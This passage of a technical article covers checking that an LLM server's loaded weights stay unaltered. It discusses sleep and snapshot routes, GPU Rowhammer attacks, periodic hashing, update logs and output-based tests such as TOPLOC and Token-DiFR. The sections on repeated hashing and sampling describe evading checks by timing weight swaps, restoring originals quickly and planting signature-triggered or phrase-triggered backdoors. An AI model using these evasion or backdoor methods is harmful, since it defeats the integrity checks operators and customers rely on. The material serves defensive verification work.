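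Engines can also move weights out of GPU memory and back. In vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, a level 1 sleep copies them to CPU memory and restores them on waking. Other software in the VM may be able to change that copy. A level 2 sleep discards the weights, and the operator then reloads them from the checkpoint or sends new ones. Reloading from the checkpoint reads the weight files a second time, with the same risks as any second read.

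Waking an engine from sleep can leave it with a mix of old and new values. vLLM can preserve selected tensors through a level 2 sleep, such as the large lookup table in DeepSeek V4.1, while the trainer replaces the rest. Tensors that the engine computes from the weights keep their old values until it recomputes them, so a digest of the named parameters could match while the model is still using stale tensors. vLLM can also reuse cached results from earlier prompts, and it identifies those results without reference to the weights. It clears this cache before a sleep by default, but if an operator turns that off, answers from the new weights could use results computed with the old ones.

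Some systems save a whole running engine so it can restart quickly. NVIDIA's Dynamo, software for serving models across many machines, does this with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running process, and a companion tool that saves the GPU's state. NVIDIA's *Cold Start and Resiliency* reports that this cuts startup time from minutes to seconds. If the saved image includes the weights, the restored engine loads them from a file that no publisher has signed. It also gets back all its variables, including any record that the weights passed a check. In a new VM, the runtime measurement registers start fresh, so software that recorded a digest before the snapshot has to record it again.

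vLLM has an experimental feature of this kind, but it holds the saved state in CPU memory and only supports waking the same engine.

Finally, processes can share weights. Dynamo's GPU Memory Service holds them in a separate process, and NVIDIA says two engines can use the same physical bytes, which stay in place if one engine crashes. A standby engine can then take over without loading anything, though NVIDIA's *Shadow Engine Failover* still recommends this only for non-production evaluation. A wrong byte in the shared memory affects every engine that uses it, and restarting an engine no longer clears it.

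Another NVIDIA tool, ModelExpress, lets a new server copy weights from one that already serves the model. NVIDIA says these weights are already processed and laid out for the engine. A tensor digest from the first server can therefore be the reference value for the others, if someone has checked the first server.

The checks described so far cover these routes as follows:

| Route | One-time file hash | dm-verity | Tensor digest at start-up |
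| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live update from a trainer | No | No | No |
| Adapter loaded on request | No | Only if it is on the verified volume | No |
| Waking from level 1 sleep | No | No | Only if repeated after waking |
| Waking from level 2 sleep, from the checkpoint | No | Yes, up to CPU memory | Only if repeated after waking |
| Restoring a snapshot | No | Only if it is on the verified volume | Only if repeated after restoring |
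| Sharing or copying loaded weights | No | No | Yes, if the new engine computes its own |

### Memory errors and other accidents

ECC handles most accidental changes in GPU memory because it repairs any single flipped bit in a block. On the workstation cards that Lin and colleagues attacked, a block is probably 16 bytes. Two flips in one block stop all running work and require a GPU reset. Three flips may cause the hardware to miscorrect the data to a different wrong value without reporting an error.

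Newer data-center GPUs recover from detected errors with less disruption, and NVIDIA lists several features for this in its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, when the GPU can confine an error to the affected application, it marks the faulty page as unusable and other work continues. At the next reset, the hardware replaces the faulty row with good memory. The affected engine has to load its weights again, which repeats any checks on loading, but an undetected error triggers none of these steps.

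ECC isn't always on. *GPUHammer* found that it slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% on an RTX A6000 workstation card. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), a paper on bit flips in cached results, reports that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four cards from a provider that didn't offer it. NVIDIA's attestation tokens have no claim for the ECC setting, so a remote customer has to rely on measured software in the VM to read it.

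The effect of a single flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models use the 16-bit format BF16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by less than 1%, which would probably go unnoticed without a hash. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶. An error that large usually makes the output unusable.

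A processor can also make arithmetic errors while the weights in memory are correct. Memory ECC doesn't detect this kind of silent data corruption. A tensor digest doesn't either, unless the fault disturbs the hashing, which causes a mismatch even though the weights are correct. An operator who gets a mismatch should take the server out of service and hash again before deciding what went wrong, ideally with a different program or by copying the tensors to the CPU.

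Software bugs can also change weights. GPU programs started by one process normally share an address space, so a program that writes past the end of its own buffer can overwrite weights. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which attackers used such bugs to tamper with models. Plugins and the custom extensions that some training frameworks install in vLLM run in the engine's process, so they can write to the weights even without a bug.

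### Rowhammer on GPUs, 2025 and 2026

Five Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory that the attacker can't write to directly, have appeared on NVIDIA GPUs since July 2025. Lin and colleagues compiled the bit-flip rates for the RTX A6000, all measured with ECC off:

| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Conditions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer (July 2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | ECC off, GPU shared with the attacker | Ruined image models' accuracy |
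| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | ECC and IOMMU off | Control of the host |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | ECC and IOMMU off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | ECC off, IOMMU on or off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | ECC on or off | Control of the host |

An IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, GPUBreach was the first of the three attacks from early 2026 to work with the IOMMU enabled.

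*GPUHammer* measures how much a single bit flip can damage a model. It tested four flips, one at a time, on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and average accuracy fell from 71% to under 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and changed the average by at most 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. The same flips did little to 32-bit models because none landed on the highest exponent bit. The paper didn't test language models.

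The later attacks are more serious for someone checking weights, even though their papers focus on taking over the computer. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory could install a working backdoor instead of only causing random damage.

In July 2025, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC for workstation and data-center GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stopped the first four attacks but not GPUThor. Lin and colleagues reported their results to NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company published a new notice on 21 August. According to OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, the notice advises using ECC together with an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each GPU, and choosing data-center products where more assurance is necessary.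 OSG adds that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. The researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November and say a complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

Lin and colleagues tested host takeover with ECC on only on the A6000, though The Next Web also reports that it worked on all four cards. With ECC on, they could use one triple flip even when the IOMMU was on, but their double flips gave control of the host only when the IOMMU was off.

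The evidence on data-center GPUs is more reassuring. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips in an A100's high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues got none in the high-bandwidth memory they tested. They warn that the A100's recovery features wouldn't stop an attack that produced a triple flip. Nobody has yet shown a bit flip on an A100, though some reports have taken this warning to mean that it is vulnerable. Its memory has built-in error correction, which could be hiding single flips.

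Lin and colleagues found that a GPU's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and that the hardware replaces a memory row only after detecting an error. Monitoring these two signals for attacks would therefore miss a triple bit flip in a weight, but recomputing the tensor's digest would reveal it.

### Hashing the weights repeatedly

If a program hashes the resident weights every T seconds and a lasting change happens at a random moment, the change stays in use for T/2 seconds on average, and about T at most, before the next check. The maximum is slightly longer than T because the change may happen just after the program has hashed that block, and it has to finish the whole digest before comparing it.

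A 140 GB model spread evenly over eight GPUs puts 17.5 GB on each. At an assumed 20 GB per second, each GPU needs about 0.9 seconds to hash its share. Sentry's results imply at least twice that speed, so this estimate is cautious. Checking once a minute uses 1.5% of GPU time, and a changed weight stays in use for 30 seconds on average. Halving that average doubles the GPU time spent on checks. Checking every 10 seconds would use 8.8% and cut the average to 5 seconds, while checking every 10 minutes would use only 0.15% but raise the average to 5 minutes.

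A 0.9-second pause would be noticeable in a chat. The program can avoid it by hashing about 290 MB every second, which takes 15 milliseconds each time, and comparing each tensor's digest as soon as it is complete. At this rate, it still reads every weight once a minute.

When a check fails, every answer since the last successful check is suspect, so the service needs to record which checks each answer falls between. A service that can't risk sending a wrong answer could hold each one until the next check passes. With checks every minute, this would delay answers by 30 seconds on average, which might be acceptable for overnight batch work but not for conversation.

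Periodic checks never detect a change that someone reverses in time. If the checks follow a fixed schedule, an attacker can swap the weights just after one and restore them just before the next. Random timing makes this risky. If the gaps between checks are random, with an average of T and a check equally likely at any moment, the chance of catching a change that lasts d seconds is

1 − e^(−d/T)

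With one check a minute on average, a 10-second swap has a 15% chance of being caught. After thirty such swaps, the chance that at least one has been caught is over 99%. But a lasting change now stays in use for T on average instead of T/2, with no fixed maximum.

Random timing helps less if the attacker can see the check begin. The backdoor by Fogel and colleagues changed 32.8 million parameters, which take up 66 MB at 16 bits each. At 10 GB per second, an attacker could restore the original values in about 7 milliseconds. The program can counter this by reading blocks in an unpredictable order. In those 7 milliseconds it would read about 0.8% of the GPU's weights, including around 60 of the backdoor's 8,000 blocks if the whole backdoor were on that GPU. But an attacker who keeps the original tensors in GPU memory could restore them much faster, and one who controls the VM's kernel could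 tamper with the hashing program itself. Repeated hashing works best against faults, bugs and attackers who can write to the weights but can't control the hashing program.

Spoczynski and Melara argue that slow checks discourage operators from verifying models often, and suggest re-hashing only the components that have changed. With a Merkle tree, this works well for an announced update, because the new tensors are already identified. It can't find an unannounced change, because nothing identifies which tensors to re-hash.

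### Preventing changes or recording them

Repeated hashing detects a change after it has happened. Other measures prevent some changes or keep a record of them:

| Cause of the change | Read-only mapping | Update features disabled | Approved updates logged | Repeated hashing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator uses an update feature | Blocks overwriting only | Prevents | Records | Detects |
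| GPU program with a bug | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Memory fault | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects |
| Attacker controls the VM's kernel | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unreliable |
| Cost in GPU time | None | None | One hash per update | Continuous |

If the weights are mapped read-only, a GPU program that tries to write to them causes a fault. This is especially useful when several engines share one copy, because a bug in one engine can't corrupt the weights the others use. The mapping protects only an address range, so an engine can still load and use different weights elsewhere, or add an adapter. The driver can also make the mapping writable again. A service that updates its weights in place has to lift the protection for each update.

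Disabling the update features is the simplest measure for a service that runs one fixed model. For vLLM, the operator leaves `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` and `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` unset and configures no weight transfer or adapter plugins. Setting the first variable turns on development mode, which enables the HTTP endpoints for both weight updates and sleep. One of the sleep endpoints can make the engine's processes run other functions, such as reloading the weights. An operator who turns on development mode just to free idle GPUs therefore also makes it possible to change the model. vLLM's optional gRPC service, a separate control interface for trusted programs running alongside the engine, offers the same functions, so a reviewer should check that too.

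A remote customer can rely on these settings only if the attested configuration covers them, including the environment variables and the list of plugins. Tinfoil's design already attests the start-up command. The settings show that certain ways of changing the weights are disabled, but not that the weights are still correct.

A service that has to update its weights can record each approved update in a runtime measurement register. A sound procedure would be:

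1. The engine pauses requests, for which vLLM has an endpoint, and clears any cached results from the old weights.
2. The trainer sends the new weights with a signed digest, and the engine finishes processing them.
3. The hashing program computes a digest of the resident weights and compares it with the signed one. If the engine has split or quantized the tensors, the signed value has to allow for that.
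4. The software extends the register with a hash of a short record containing the digest and an update number, and adds the same record to a public log.
5. The engine resumes.

A verifier can replay the log, check the result against the register and read the current digest. The software extends the register before the engine resumes, so every answer comes from weights recorded in the log. An operator can't erase a bad update by reinstalling the old weights, since that only adds another record. For an adapter, the record should also contain the base model's digest, the adapter's name and its scaling factor.

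The log covers only updates that follow this procedure, so the measured code must not allow any other way to change the weights. A verifier also needs to know which version produced an answer. The server can include the update number in each response and sign it with the key from the attestation report. A training run that updates the model every minute would add 1,440 records a day. That is very little data, but someone has to decide which updates to approve. In practice, updates would be approved automatically with the trainer's signing key, so customers would be trusting whoever holds that key.

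## Testing the loaded weights through the model's outputs

Logs and digests of the resident weights depend on software that runs on the operator's machine. A customer with a trusted copy of the weights can instead run a prompt and the service's answer through that copy to see whether it could have produced the answer. This tests whatever weights the GPU used, however they were loaded, and needs no special hardware.

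Checking an answer takes less GPU time than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process an existing text in a single pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that this often gives 3–5 times the throughput.

The check usually can't require identical numbers. GPUs round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the server's load. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that holds all three constant. Two H100 machines produced matching hashes of their tokens and logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) in all 10,000 runs. However, the logits from an A100 and an H100 differed by about 10⁻⁷, which is enough to change a hash. A verifier with different hardware therefore has to allow some tolerance, and can miss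 a small change to the weights as a result.

### INTELLECT-2's two checks

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using GPUs that volunteers contributed over the internet. The volunteers' machines, called workers, wrote solutions to math and coding problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Trusted central machines trained the model on these solutions and sent out new weights, 62 GB at a time.

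Each worker downloads the weights in pieces, assembles them and compares the checkpoint's SHA-256 digest with one from the training machines. If the digests differ, the worker discards the checkpoint and tries the next version, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

This file check protects honest workers, who risk a penalty for submitting text from the wrong weights. It gives Prime Intellect no evidence about dishonest ones, who could still load a smaller model. For that, the project uses TOPLOC, a proof scheme by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*:

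1. For every 32 tokens it generates, the worker takes the model's final hidden values, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. It picks the 128 largest and notes their positions.
2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes. For a model with 4,096 hidden values per token, storing them all at 16 bits would take 262 KB.
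3. The worker submits the text with the proofs. A trusted validator runs the text through the correct weights, finds its own 128 largest values and reads the polynomial at those positions.
4. The validator compares the two sets. For weights in BF16, up to 38 of the 128 values may differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size. Among the rest, the fraction parts, which run from 0 to 127, may differ by up to 10 on average and 8 at the median.

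Rounding can change which values make the top 128, so the validator may look up a position that wasn't on the worker's list. The polynomial then gives a meaningless number. The allowance of 38 mismatches is partly for these cases.

Building the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%. The validators checked random subsets of the submissions, typically within a minute. If a submission failed, Prime Intellect rejected it, penalized the worker and removed it from the pool.

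### How reliable the proofs are

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in their tests. In a larger trial in July 2025, volunteers with 1,253 GPUs generated four million samples. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties, which it gives as a false positive rate of 0.000925%, and says that checking a proof took about 25 times less compute than redoing the work.

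The false positive rate is 37 divided by four million, which counts every penalty as a mistake. The true rate is lower if some of those workers really cheated, and the rate per check is higher if the validators checked only some of the samples, as in INTELLECT-2. The rate isn't worrying in either case, but the post doesn't estimate how many cheaters went undetected.

Ong and colleagues list 8-bit inference, speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts text for the large one to accept or reject) and slight fine-tuning as difficult cases. Karvonen and colleagues say that a single threshold for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization. This seems to conflict with Jaghouar and colleagues' statement that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. The problem is probably the single threshold, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier for each model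 on TOPLOC's measurements, it detected 4-bit quantization from a small number of tokens.

The difficulty of detecting slight fine-tuning matters for INTELLECT-2 because each new checkpoint is a slightly fine-tuned version of the last. A worker that kept using the previous checkpoint might well pass the test. That would do little harm here, since in smaller experiments, training on text from weights up to four steps old worked just as well.

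A valid proof also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A worker could have a small model write the answer, run it through the correct model once and build a valid proof from that pass. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this takes as many resources as honest work. That is true for memory, because the correct weights have to be loaded, but by their estimate a single pass takes much less computing time than generation.

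INTELLECT-2 therefore has separate checks on how the worker chose its tokens. The validator checks the probability the correct model gives each token. In honestly generated text, these probabilities cluster near 1, while text from a smaller model adds a second cluster near 0. A worker might also save computation by stopping early, so the validator accepts an ending only if the correct model gave it a probability above 0.1 or the text reached the maximum length. Workers can't pick easy problems either, because a formula determines which problems they get.

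### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the tokens. Engines such as vLLM choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. If v is the token that the verifier would have chosen and c is the one the provider returned, the score is

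(logit of v + T × noise of v) − (logit of c + T × noise of c)

where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. The score is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% do for an honest provider. When rounding changes the choice, the two totals were usually close, so the score is small. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with those of honest set-ups.

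The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for most configurations. The honest set-ups included two kinds of GPU and different ways of splitting the model. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case, are below. AUC is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stricter version of AUC counts only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches.

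| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A few long answers are therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights. The "8-bit cache" columns are for a server that had the correct weights but stored its intermediate results in 8 bits. The test flags this too, so a bad score doesn't prove that the weights are wrong.

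A model with the correct weights can score worse than a 4-bit version if it runs on a different inference engine. When the team ran the correct weights in Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM, the average score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version. A verifier who doesn't know which engine a provider uses could therefore wrongly accuse an honest provider. The team left these runs out of the honest group for its main results.

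Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR has the provider send compressed hidden values. It detected 4-bit weights from 2 tokens and required sending 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Most customers can't get the seed, but they don't need it at temperature zero, where the engine always takes the highest logit. In November 2025, the team used this to test five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq scored close to the full-precision reference and Silicon Flow close to the 8-bit one, matching what each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A provider could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

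### Testing ordinary text

Some tests need neither a seed nor special settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for a provider that sends a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. The customer runs each answer through the reference weights and measures how surprising its tokens are:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores in the batch balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if that count is higher than honest configurations of the model would normally produce.

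Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models. With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each endpoint. They then simulated providers that substituted another model for 10% of requests. The test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type, with a median of 99%. An audit cost under $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

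The test is much weaker when the substitute is similar to the claimed model. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The test is also poor at detecting quantization, because its honest configurations include 4-bit weights. The three Qwen endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed almost every time. But an endpoint that added its own system prompt failed up to 99% of audits.

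An earlier test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, did target quantization. For each of 100 prompts, the test ranks one answer from the provider among 100 from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. The detection rate, averaged over every possible fraction of substituted answers, was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, with 500 trials per setting. The test has a false alarm rate of about 5%, so it hardly detected 8-bit weights.

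### When the customer has no reference copy

All of these tests need the correct weights, so a customer of a closed model can't run them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it returns. They demonstrated the method on 131 live endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable tests. The method can show that something changed, but not which model the service was running originally.

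In another approach, the provider does the checking and proves the result. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model. For audited requests, it proves how far the logits it used were from that model's, without revealing the weights. The proof links the answers to the committed model, but the customer still needs a reason to believe that the provider committed to the right one.

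### Which requests to check

Proofs are expensive, so Guo and colleagues audit only a random sample of requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test recognizes 1% of the bad answers with no false alarms. To catch the provider with 95% probability, the auditor needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

If the provider cheats on only one request in a thousand, the number rises to about 300,000.

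The calculation assumes that the provider can't tell which requests are audits. INTELLECT-2 addresses this well because its validators choose what to check after the workers have submitted their text. Similarly, a customer can replay a random sample of their real traffic instead of sending special test prompts. Checking past outputs can also catch temporary changes to the weights. If an operator swaps the weights for ten seconds between two memory hashes, the answers from those ten seconds are still available to check.

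Sampling works poorly against an edit that changes outputs only on rare inputs. The backdoor by Fogel and colleagues, for example, responds to a secret phrase that an auditor is unlikely to include in a test prompt. Replaying real traffic could catch it, but only if the sample includes a request with the phrase. The correct model would then assign a low probability to the recorded answer to a harmful request. If an attacker uses the phrase ten times and the auditor replays a random 1% of traffic, the chance of replaying at least one of those requests is under 10%.

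Testing with more prompts may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to build one that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature. Without the attacker's key, finding an input that triggers it is as hard as forging the signature, even for someone who can compare the model's answers with the original's. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. A tensor digest would reveal the altered weights without triggering the backdoor, as long as the reference value came from the clean model.
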